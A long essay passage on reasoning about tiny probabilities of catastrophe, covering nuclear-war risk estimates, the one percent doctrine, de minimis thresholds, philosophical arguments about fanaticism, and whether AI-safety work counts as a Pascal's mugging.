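The famous probability appeared much later, in the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of an interview with Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive during the project, so a chance at that limit would have meant around 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

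There are good reasons to doubt that the limit existed. No known wartime document contains it. In a memoir published three years before Buck's article, Compton described a different standard, that nobody should build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. The calculation also compared a rate of heating with a rate of cooling, and there is no obvious way to get a probability of three in a million from that comparison. Any such figure would have had to be an estimate of the chance that the physicists were wrong.

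The calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere could have been wrong. In 1954, designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Their mistake shows that capable physicists could make a serious error about a nuclear reaction they had studied closely. It does not show that the atmosphere was ever in danger, since the ignition calculation rested on different physics.

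### Nuclear war without an agreed probability

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but those 81 years do not show that the risk is tiny. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, there would still be a 44% chance of going 81 years without one.

The cryptographer Martin Hellman argues that even a rough estimate of the risk of nuclear deterrence failing would help. He would accept a risk of 1 in 100 million a year. At 1% a year, a child born today would more likely than not see a nuclear war in their lifetime. These rates differ by a factor of a million, so we could distinguish between them even with an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten.

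American officials have mostly done without an estimate of the overall risk of nuclear war. Scouras writes in *Reflections* that the risk of deterrence failing has generally been judged in a "highly intuitive manner". Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine the methods in use. Their report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), found many analyses of narrower questions, such as how well defences would work, but few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war.

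One exception was a tool at US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. Its analysts update an assessment for each nuclear-armed adversary every day, and the commander sends a weekly summary to the defense secretary. Officials briefed the president on it directly at least twice early in the Russia–Ukraine crisis. But the tool is qualitative and leaves out accidental launches and the risks from minor conflicts. Other agencies either did not know about it or dismissed it. The Pentagon's models of the consequences were also incomplete. They concentrated on immediate military effects such as blast and omitted fires, changes in climate and social collapse.

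Bureaucracy is only one reason for this reluctance. Another is that a rival government, unlike an asteroid, reacts to almost everything its opponent does. A country that takes longer to confirm a warning is less likely to retaliate by mistake, but it may also make a surprise attack more tempting. The earlier National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concluded that past cases are too rare to support an empirical estimate of the risk. It suggested that comparing the risk under different policies may be more useful to a decision maker than estimating the risk itself.

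### What experts think the risk is

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for both kinds of estimate in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. They surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The table also includes results from the 2022 tournament, reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*. The annual figures assume the risk is the same every year.

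| Event | Deadline | Experts (annual) | Superforecasters (annual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | 2045 | 5% (0.26%) | 1% (0.05%) |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | 8% (0.11%) | 4% (0.05%) |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 2100 | 0.55% (0.007%) | 0.074% (0.001%) |

The tournament's nuclear figures for experts come from only about a dozen people. Its superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI was about five times more likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Uncertainty about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, was a major source of disagreement about extinction.

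These forecasts have much the same weaknesses as forecasts about AI. In a 2005 survey, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that is only weak evidence that the estimate was wrong, because an event with a 20% chance doesn't happen four times out of five.

Estimates of what policies would achieve may be more useful. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' study thought a secure crisis network linking the leaders of nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%. Spending $500 million to promote the network would raise its chance of adoption from 15% to 25%. Multiplying this 10-point gain by the 25% cut and the 5% baseline gives a risk reduction of 0.125 percentage points, which would avert at least 12,500 expected deaths at about $40,000 each. Using the superforecasters' lower figures, the same spending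 would avert about 1,200 expected deaths at roughly $420,000 each.

Both costs are far below the $10 million per life that American agencies accept for safety rules, although they leave out the cost of running the network. The two groups' estimates of the risk of war differ fivefold, but both groups could support this spending. If the superforecasters' other figures stayed the same, the spending would fail the $10 million standard only if the baseline fell below about 0.04%, so the argument is not Pascalian. Its weakest part is the 25% or 15% cut in risk, since nobody has tested such a network in a nuclear crisis.

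### The one percent doctrine

American officials took a very different approach to nuclear terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Two months later, Vice President Dick Cheney attended a briefing about Pakistani nuclear scientists who might be helping al-Qaeda. He responded that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build or develop a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it ...", according to the journalist Ron Suskind, who read out the remark in PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*.

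The doctrine is partly sensible. Intelligence agencies rarely have conclusive evidence of a plot, and a 1% chance of a nuclear attack on a city is large. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance means 1,000 expected deaths, which easily justifies questioning the scientists and securing nuclear material. George Tenet, the CIA director, soon flew to Pakistan to press its government about the scientists.

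But treating the 1% as a certainty means acting as if all 100,000 deaths would otherwise happen. Suppose a military response would prevent the attack but kill 5,000 people. At 1%, it would kill five times as many people as it saved on average, but under the doctrine it would be treated as saving a net 95,000. The response would also be the same whether the chance of an attack was 1%, 50% or 99%, so better intelligence could not change it unless it pushed the estimate below 1%. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind said the rule "separates analysis from action".

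The rule also can't be applied consistently. If an invasion might have a 1% chance of provoking a nuclear attack, the rule would require officials both to invade and not to invade. There are also far too many 1% threats to treat each as a certainty, and Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) pointed out that the Bush administration did not try to do so. Officials must have used some other judgment to choose which threats to act on, and the doctrine gave them no reason to explain that judgment.

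Cheney's doctrine differs from Pascal's mugging because it has a floor of 1%, so a mugger with a one-in-a-quadrillion story would get nothing. Above that floor, though, it also ignores how likely the threat is. Carnegie Endowment (2006) criticized it for turning mere suspicion into certainty. The fear that Iraq might be helping terrorists acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons became one of the main public arguments for the 2003 invasion, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. This alone does not show that the decision was wrong, since a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist. But deciding to start a war that would foreseeably kill many thousands of people required an estimate of how likely Iraq was to arm terrorists, and under the doctrine any estimate of 1% or more would have justified the same response.

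## Is there a probability small enough to ignore?

Philosophers have proposed ignoring probabilities below some cut-off, with suggestions ranging from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 2 quadrillion. Every one of these cut-offs leads to absurd choices in some cases, and so does the view that no chance is too small to matter if the stakes are high enough. AI policy mostly doesn't depend on which view is right, because nearly all estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe this century are above 1 in 10,000.

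### Thresholds from Buffon to the Supreme Court

A de minimis threshold is a probability below which a decision maker ignores a risk. The idea began with a coin game that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713. The player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so they are infinite. Bernoulli thought nobody sensible would pay even 20 coins to play, and concluded that people should ignore very improbable outcomes.

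Later writers gave "very improbable" a numerical threshold, as Kosonen (2022) recounts in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. The last column below shows what the game is worth to someone who ignores every outcome less likely than the threshold.

| Proposer | Threshold | Reason | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 18th century | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore | $13 |
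| Condorcet, 18th century | 1 in 144,768 | The gap between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, which keeps nobody awake | $17 |
| Bradley Monton, 2019 | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Personal judgment, which may vary within reason | $50 |

American law has a threshold too, though a vague one. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1 without first showing that the old limit left workers at significant risk. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, said that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline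 vapor. Those odds differ by a factor of a million, and the agency had to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. It adopted the stricter limit again in 1987, after calculating the risk.

Monton argues for a threshold on the grounds that people live only once. The usual case for maximizing expected value is that average winnings approach it over many repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-two-quadrillion gamble that often. Wilkinson (2020) replies in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that this argument suits choices about one's own life better than moral choices, because the state of the world depends on what a great many people do, and some of their long shots will eventually pay off. This reply is weak at Monton's odds, because eight billion people would each have to take about 250,000 such gambles before they could expect a single success.

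The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues instead that nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so any usable rule must let people treat a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson answers that the same tolerance would apply to the new cut-off. Someone who may ignore one in a million may also ignore two in a million, then three, and so on up to certainty. A threshold therefore needs some reason to stop where it does. (Another philosopher, Martin Smith, avoids choosing a number by ignoring outcomes that are abnormal rather than improbable.)

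### Ordinary caution at one in a million

People who work on existential risk often point out that society routinely guards against very unlikely accidents. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the chance that an engine failure will bring down a particular flight is below one in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure and plan their response before every takeoff. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend giving priority to the far future, use the examples of helmets and seat belts, which nobody considers fanatical. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay that criticizes their argument, they put the risk of death at about one in a million for every 35 miles cycled or 500 miles driven.

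The essay rightly objects that wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, whereas fanaticism would require unlimited sacrifice. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10, which is more than enough to justify a moment's inconvenience but far too little to justify giving up driving. The examples show that a one-in-a-million risk is large enough to matter, but not that it can justify a huge sacrifice, or what people should do about a chance of 10^−20.

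A defender of Buffon's threshold might say that drivers wear seat belts because of their lifetime risk of dying in a crash, which the essay puts at about 1 in 100. This defense applies the threshold to a total, so someone has to decide which risks to add together.

### Risks that vanish when divided

Suppose a disaster could happen in a hundred different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The total risk is about 1 in 1,000. A planner using Buffon's threshold would ignore the disaster if they judged each way separately, but act on it if they judged the total risk. If the disaster would kill everyone alive, ignoring it would mean ignoring 8 million expected deaths. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that anyone who ignores improbable possibilities will make decisions that depend on how they divide those possibilities up.

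As one repair, Kosonen considers ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, for example the worst and best 1 in 10,000 of the total probability. All hundred routes lead to the same terrible outcome, so they rank together at the bad end, and nine-tenths of their combined probability still counts.

Repeating a small risk causes a similar problem. Buffon's 1 in 10,000 is a daily risk, and someone who took it every day for a year would have a 3.6% chance of dying. The Supreme Court's one-in-a-billion risk, which Stevens considered plainly insignificant, came from a single drink of water. A person who drank eight glasses a day for 70 years would take that risk about 200,000 times, for a total risk of about 1 in 5,000. If all 230 million Americans of 1980 had drunk that much, about 670 of them would have died from it each year.

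Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson turned such problems into a dilemma in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020). If people judge small risks one at a time, they may ignore a death that is certain to happen. For example, if a factory knows that one of its 20,000 bottles contains poison, each customer's risk is only half of Buffon's threshold, yet somebody will die. If people must instead add up all the small risks before ignoring any, they need more time and information than anyone has, and the threshold no longer saves any work. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney concludes from their paper that consistently ignoring small chances of catastrophe can make catastrophe nearly inevitable in the long run.

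This is a strong objection to a threshold as a basic principle of rationality. It is weaker against a rule of thumb for an agency that reviews a whole class of risks at once, since the agency can add them up. Someone must still decide whether the threshold applies to one person's act or to a whole policy.

### Paying for what was free

Kosonen thinks the hardest problem with ignoring small probabilities may be the money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have had for nothing. Kosonen describes one that works on people who ignore whatever they know will not happen, and a similar one works on someone who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000.

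1. The victim holds a lottery ticket that pays $1,000 if at least five numbers match, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000. Another ticket pays $1 billion if all seven match, a chance of one in a million. The victim considers the second ticket worthless.
2. If the victim learns that at least five numbers matched, the chance that all seven did rises to 1 in 1,000. The victim would then gladly swap a certain $1,000 for the second ticket.
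3. The victim can foresee this. A plan to swap amounts to holding the worthless ticket from the start, so the victim pays 50 cents today for a promise that nobody will offer the swap.

The victim could have kept the first ticket for free by refusing the swap. People who keep a resolution to refuse the swap avoid the loss, but they must turn down a bet with an expected value of $1 million at the moment they want to take it.

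### Two thousand good trades

Thresholds cause trouble, but doing without them also has strange results. Suppose someone is certain of one more happy year of life. A stranger offers ten times as many years in exchange for cutting the probability of getting them by 1%. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does the same offer made again.

| Trades accepted | Chance of getting the prize | Prize in happy years |
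|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 100 | 37% | 10^100 |
| 917 | Just under 1 in 10,000 | 10^917 |
| 2,000 | About 2 in a billion | 10^2,000 |

After 2,000 trades, this person has given up a sure year of life for almost certain death. The expected value rose almost tenfold at every step. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of responding to such a series has one of three unattractive features:

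- **Recklessness.** A reckless person takes all the trades, and so accepts fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** A timid person refuses some trade, however much larger the prize becomes. With Buffon's threshold, this is the 917th, which would lower the chance from 1.004 to 0.994 in 10,000.
- **Non-transitivity.** Someone may hold that each trade is an improvement but that the last position is no better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the rule that an option which beats a second one must also beat everything that the second one beats.

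Timidity may seem the mildest of these. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Francis compares it to sitting at home without toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes giving chances gradually less weight as they approach the threshold. That makes the refusal less abrupt, but the person still turns down the trade that crosses the threshold, however large the prize.

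Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timid people must care about irrelevant things. The table shows two ways of creating happy lives nearby, and what happens in a distant galaxy that nobody here can affect.

| | 99% case | 1% case |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1, nearby | 1,000 lives | 0 |
| Option 2, nearby | 0 | 100 lives |
| Distant galaxy, either way | 100 lives | 0 |
| Total with option 1 | 1,100 lives | 0 |
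| Total with option 2 | 100 lives | 100 lives |

Option 1 is obviously better if we consider only what happens nearby, since it offers a much higher chance of many more lives. But when all lives are counted, it trades a certain 100 lives for a 99% chance of 1,100, and a timid person must refuse this kind of trade at some point. The same construction works with smaller probabilities. Timid people must therefore sometimes reject the obviously better option because of events in a galaxy they cannot affect.

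### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson concludes that people should accept fanaticism, because rejecting it is worse. The intuition against it is strong, but intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

Suppose a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people, however large, is never better than saving 100 people for certain. Wilkinson asks how that gamble compares with saving one person for certain. If some version of the gamble is better, it stops being better when both numbers of people are multiplied by 100, although the choice has the same structure. If no version is better than even a trivial certain benefit, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that the largest imaginable benefit at the lower probability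 is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Wilkinson's most original argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, a civilization about which historians know little. It relies on stochastic dominance, the widely accepted principle that an option is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose our uncertainty about how much good the world has contained, including in the Indus Valley, is very wide, on the scale of a million lives. (The curve has to have a particular shape, such as a Cauchy distribution, which gives extreme values more weight than the usual bell curve.)

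Saving one person for certain then adds about 0.3 in a million to the chance that the world's total value exceeds the middle of the range. A one-in-a-million chance of an enormous gain adds 0.5 in a million, because half of the time the total would otherwise have fallen short. If the possible gain is large enough, the gamble also does at least as well at every other level, so it is better by stochastic dominance. But if archaeologists removed the uncertainty, opponents of fanaticism would go back to preferring to save one person for certain, whatever the archaeologists had found. They know this in advance and must choose the gamble anyway, which Wilkinson considers deeply irrational.

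### Fanatics have the same problems

This argument also counts against fanatics, who likewise make choices that any possible discovery would reverse. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, considers two versions of Bernoulli's game that pay in happy lives instead of dollars, one of which always pays slightly more. The more generous game is better by stochastic dominance, so the fanatic chooses it. But a fanatic values an unplayed game above any finite number of lives. Whatever the chosen game turns out to pay, the fanatic will then prefer the other game, which is still unplayed.

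Kosonen shows that this also makes fanatics vulnerable to a money pump. They would pay $100 to exchange the result of the generous game for the other game, and knowing this, they would pay $50 beforehand to stop anyone from offering the exchange.

Russell also weakens the argument from the distant galaxy, which relies on the general principle that events we cannot affect never change which option is better. Suppose a game *W* yields 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Games *X* and *Y* each yield one life fewer, so *W* is better than either. Russell links the coin flips so that whenever one of *X* and *Y* yields a lot, the other yields a single life. Together, *X* and *Y* then yield exactly as many lives as two copies of *W* in every case. If distant events never mattered, two copies of *W* (one here and one far away) would have to be better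 than *X* and *Y* together, which is impossible. A narrower principle, limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes, avoids this problem and still supports fanaticism, but Russell sees no clear reason to accept it after giving up the general one. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

### Small differences instead of small probabilities

Tarsney thinks the debate has concentrated on the wrong kind of case. Someone working to prevent extinction usually faces a substantial risk that their work changes very slightly, for example from 5% to 4.9999999%, rather than a choice between certain doom and a one-in-a-billion chance of survival. Ignoring outcomes below some probability threshold doesn't help here, because neither extinction nor survival is improbable. To resist fanaticism in such cases, people would have to ignore small differences in probability.

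Tarsney proves that people cannot always ignore small probabilities consistently. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations, and someone will receive 1,001 happy days whichever one occurs. An offer adds one day in every situation but then removes 1,001 days from the first. If this person always puts a sure gain ahead of a 1-in-1,000 chance of loss, they accept. The next offer adds a day in every situation and removes 1,001 from the second, and so on. After 1,000 offers, they have 1,000 days in every situation, one fewer than at the start, even though each offer looked like an improvement.

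If people ignore only much smaller differences, such as one in a quadrillion, the cycle takes a quadrillion steps, and nobody could exploit it in practice. Tarsney still thinks the inconsistency is a serious problem and prefers a middle position, in which neither fanaticism nor its opposite is rationally required. On this view, people may decline long shots for a long time, as long as they keep track of their earlier choices and stop before those choices together make them certain to be worse off.

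### Putting a ceiling on value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that value has an upper limit. Suppose the value of a world with *N* happy lives is:

value = *N* / (*N* + 10 billion)

This value never reaches 1, so a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives is worth less than one-billionth, and saving eleven lives for certain is worth more than that. The standard axioms of expected utility theory also imply that value is bounded.

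Its moral implications are harder to accept. Each extra life counts for less when more people have existed, so the importance of saving someone today depends on how many people lived in ancient Egypt. Kosonen adds that, close to the limit, a vast number of extra happy lives can count for less than one person's headache.

A ceiling also doesn't always prevent fanatical choices, as Tarsney points out. Suppose the chance of extinction soon is one in a million, and that 8 billion people will ever live if it happens and 10^16 if it doesn't. Someone who simply counts lives would prefer reducing that risk to saving one person for certain if the reduction were larger than 10 in 10^17. With the formula above, a reduction of about 6 in 10^17 is enough. The ceiling shrinks the value of saving the person more than the value of preventing extinction, because that person will almost certainly live in a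 world with so many people that one more life adds almost nothing.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes a more relaxed view in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He argues that formal decision theory is one tool among others, and that if it produces paradoxes when the values are huge, people can do without it, as they did for most of history. That is sensible for someone facing Pascal's mugger, but a regulator who has to explain a decision still needs to say when the theory stops working.

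### Where the AI estimates fall

The table puts estimates of AI risk on the same scale as the thresholds. A decrease of 1 in the first column means a tenfold drop in probability. The probabilities cover different periods, so small differences between them mean little.

| Power of ten | Probability | AI estimate | Threshold or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 20% | Worried specialists: existential catastrophe by 2100 | |
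| −1.7 | 2% | LEAP experts: a tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | |
| −2.0 | 1% | | International asteroid warning |
| −2.4 | 0.38% | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | |
| −2.9 | 0.12% | Sceptics: existential catastrophe by 2100 | |
| −3.0 | 1 in 1,000 | | Supreme Court's example of a risk that may be significant |
| −4.0 | 1 in 10,000 | | Buffon; yearly US goal for reactor core damage |
| −5.2 | 1 in 144,768 | | Condorcet |
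| −6.0 | 1 in a million | Superforecasters: extinction by 2030 | Driving 500 miles; limit for a nuclear weapon in an accident |
| −7.5 | 1 in 30 million | College graduates asked for "1 in X": extinction by 2100 | |
| −9.0 | 1 in a billion | | Supreme Court's example of an insignificant risk |
| −15.3 | 1 in 2 quadrillion | | Monton |

Even the sceptics' estimate for this century is twelve times Buffon's threshold, but it averages about 1 in 65,000 a year, which is below the threshold. A government that applied Buffon's rule to each year's risk separately would ignore a danger that it would take seriously over the whole century. This is a good reason to assess AI risk over the full period in which it might arise.

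The philosophical dispute begins to matter at probabilities of around one in a billion. At $1.3 million per life, the worldwide figure from the pandemic calculation, removing a one-in-a-million risk that everyone now alive dies would be worth about $10 billion. The value falls to about $10 million for a one-in-a-billion risk and about $10,000 for a one-in-a-trillion risk. To justify serious spending on a risk that small, we would have to include the value of protecting future generations and accept that such a small chance of protecting them should count in full.

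Tarsney's earlier work also suggests that chances of about one in a billion still deserve their normal weight. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) relies on stochastic dominance alone, which leaves people much more freedom to decline very improbable gambles but sets no general cut-off. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney concludes that dominance still requires people to take many one-in-a-billion gambles, and probably some with much longer odds, because they are so uncertain about how much value the universe contains.

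A policy usually removes only part of a risk, so its supporters should apply the same test to that part. A measure that removed one-hundredth of the sceptics' 0.12% would lower the risk by about 1 in 83,000. Supporters could defend the measure, and opponents could reject it as too expensive, without first settling whether fanaticism is true.

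## Does the likelihood of the catastrophe matter, or the chance of preventing it?

The chance of preventing a catastrophe matters more for a decision than how likely the catastrophe is. Even if a disaster is very likely, a particular person may have almost no chance of stopping it. The likelihood matters mainly because it limits how much risk anyone can remove.

### The coin at the end of time

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this point with a thought experiment in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026). God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he reminds you how many people's fates depend on the coin. He adds that this can't be a Pascal's mugging,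 because the chance of hell is 50%.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is honest, and 10 quadrillion people are waiting for the result. Half the time the coin would have landed heads anyway, so giving him the wallet lowers the chance of hell by one in 2 quadrillion. On average that saves five people from hell, so paying has the higher expected value. If five isn't enough, he can claim that more people are waiting. Despite the 50%, this is the same problem as the original mugging.

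The quantity that matters is:

risk reduction = probability of catastrophe if you don't act − probability if you do

The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if you don't act. People who answer the charge of Pascalian reasoning by putting the chance of extinction at 10% or 20% have given only this baseline. They also need to show that the person they are asking to act can change that probability.

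Readers of Thornley's post replied that the charge of Pascalian reasoning is often about what society should do, not one person. In that case, a high baseline probability of catastrophe may be a good enough answer, since few people doubt that governments acting together could reduce the risk substantially, though it is much less obvious that one person could.

### Gowers's eight million lives

In the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then set up an institute to recruit other mathematicians. Timothy Gowers (2026) explained in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* why he had joined the institute's advisory panel despite not knowing how worried to be. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he wrote, the expected number of lives saved is over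 eight million.

The calculation is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, because a thousandth of the world's population is a little over eight million. If it meant a thousandth of the existing risk, the result would be about 800,000 lives with a baseline risk of 10%, or about 10,000 with the 0.12% that the sceptics gave in the 2023 debate.

Gowers supposes that mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but how demanding that is depends on the initial risk. They would have to remove a hundredth of the risk if it started at 10%, but five-sixths of it if it started at 0.12%.

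If 1,000 mathematicians achieved the reduction together, their average share would be one in a million, or about 8,000 expected lives. A share would be as small as the mugger's one in a quadrillion only if the 0.1 points were split among a trillion people. But the average can greatly overstate what one more recruit adds. A recruit who proves a theorem that somebody else would have proved a month later has only brought it forward by a month. A recruit who adds a hundredth of the average share still saves 80 lives in expectation, but every share is zero if the whole project fails to affect how companies build AI.

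### A person, a funder and a government

Thornley thinks that one person's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough that acting on it isn't Pascalian, partly because almost anyone is at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. That is a weak argument, since a short chain of acquaintances can still carry very little influence. Suppose each of four people has a 1 in 100 chance of passing a message on persuasively. The message then gets through one time in 100 million. If it led to a decision that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, sending it would reduce the risk by an average of one in 10 billion, which amounts to slightly less than one expected life saved. That easily justifies an hour writing a letter, but someone choosing a 40-year career could reasonably hope to do more good elsewhere.

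A funder can pay for many people's work. In a separate paper on tiny probabilities and the far future, Kosonen assumes a 0.1% chance that AI causes extinction within a century and supposes that $1 billion of safety work would reduce that risk by a hundredth. Kosonen considers this reduction, 1 in 100,000, conservative. Counting only people alive today, it would save 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each. Kosonen's figure for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, is $4,000 per life, so a funder who ignored future generations should buy bed nets. Kosonen calculates that AI safety work is more cost-effective if humanity would otherwise last another 265 years. The argument for funding it therefore depends on counting future people, but doesn't require septillions of them.

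Gowers supposes a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points, which is ambitious by Kosonen's estimate. It is a hundred times the cut Kosonen expects from $1 billion, and would eliminate all the risk Kosonen assumes.

Governments have more direct power. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that the US government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand people have the necessary expertise and the work needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of very complex machines. His claim is about what a determined government could do. The effect of a particular bill also depends on whether it passes, whether officials enforce it and whether other countries carry on regardless.

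| Decision | Assumed risk reduction | Expected lives saved, of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One person sends a message through four others | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| One of 1,000 mathematicians takes an average share of Gowers's 0.1 points | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| A funder spends $1 billion, on Kosonen's assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| A government removes a tenth of a 2% risk of extinction | 1 in 500 | 16 million |

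### When small contributions add up

Someone might accept the government's reason to act but still ignore the person's, because the person's chance of making a difference is so small. Kosonen argues that ignoring such small chances defeats joint efforts, using the example of an asteroid heading for Earth and many cheap defences that are each very unlikely to work. Suppose 100,000 towns each own a rocket with a 1 in 20,000 chance of deflecting the asteroid. A town that ignored chances below 1 in 10,000, as Buffon suggested, would not launch its rocket. If every town did the same, the asteroid would hit, although launching all the rockets would have given a 99.3% chance of stopping it. Kosonen concludes that people deciding whether to contribute should consider the chance that the joint effort succeeds.

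But no town controls the others, and if one town launches alone, its chance of success is still only 1 in 20,000. People who judge an act only by its consequences have no obvious reason to assign their own rocket a probability that depends on everyone else's. They could follow whatever rule would work best if everyone followed it, or treat their own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose, but philosophers dispute both ideas. A government that owns all the rockets doesn't face this problem. Neither does a town that gives small probabilities their full weight, since a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 400,000 expected lives.

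Voting is a familiar parallel. Suppose one vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a national election, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The vote is worth $3,000 to the country, and hardly anyone would call casting it Pascalian. *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* gives the similar example of a pilot's pre-flight briefing, which isn't Pascalian either, even though a pilot who skips one will probably manage anyway.

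These parallels show that a contribution can be tiny and still worth making, but they are weaker evidence that AI safety work is such a contribution. Officials count votes by a known rule, and accident investigators can trace which procedures prevent crashes. Someone who publishes a paper on AI safety gets no comparable feedback, and the paper might even help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

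### Many gods, and actions that backfire

The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager also works against the stranger in the alley. For all the victim knows, the stranger will make the coin land tails if he gets the wallet. If that is just as likely as the stranger keeping his promise, the two possibilities cancel, and handing over the wallet does not reduce the risk, however many people are waiting.

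The programmer Bram Cohen makes a related point about con artists who claim to be aliens in need of vast resources. Anyone who pays them may have nothing left when a real alien turns up. Cohen would therefore tell anyone making this claim that he is willing to help in principle but needs evidence first.

The argument that opposite possibilities cancel out is only a partial defence against Pascalian reasoning. Even if we have no reason to think one possibility likelier than its opposite, their probabilities could still differ slightly, and with large enough stakes even a minute difference would decide the matter. The defence works only for someone who refuses to act on such a difference without evidence for it.

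There is a realistic chance that a precaution against AI catastrophe would help cause one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that destabilizing advances in AI could make war between great powers more likely, and that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking or virology would help rogue actors cause a catastrophe. A country that races ahead in the name of safety might therefore provoke its rivals, and sharing its models might arm terrorists. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues expect the current race to end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. They propose delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Their plan would reduce the danger of one company or government controlling everything, but it could increase the danger from the spread of AI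 that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

Other critics say that a pause would drive development into secrecy. The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator* assumes by default that a pause would leave 12 secret laboratories, each with a 38% chance of causing doom, and that all 12 must succeed for humanity to survive. The chance of doom is then 1 − 0.62^12, or 99.7%. For open development, the calculator assumes that one success is enough. Most of the difference between the two results comes from that assumption. If all the laboratories had to succeed under open development too, 30 of them with the calculator's 8% risk each would give a 92% chance of doom. It also isn't clear why one laboratory's success would help if another's failure had already killed everyone. The calculator shows how a pause could backfire but gives no evidence that it would.

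Suppose the baseline risk is 10%. A treaty would cut it to 5% if countries complied, but raise it to 15% if development went underground. Someone who gives compliance a 60% chance expects the treaty to lower the risk by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives on average. Someone who gives it a 40% chance expects the treaty to raise the risk by the same amount, killing 80 million people on average. They disagree about whether the treaty would do more good than harm even though they agree on the baseline risk.

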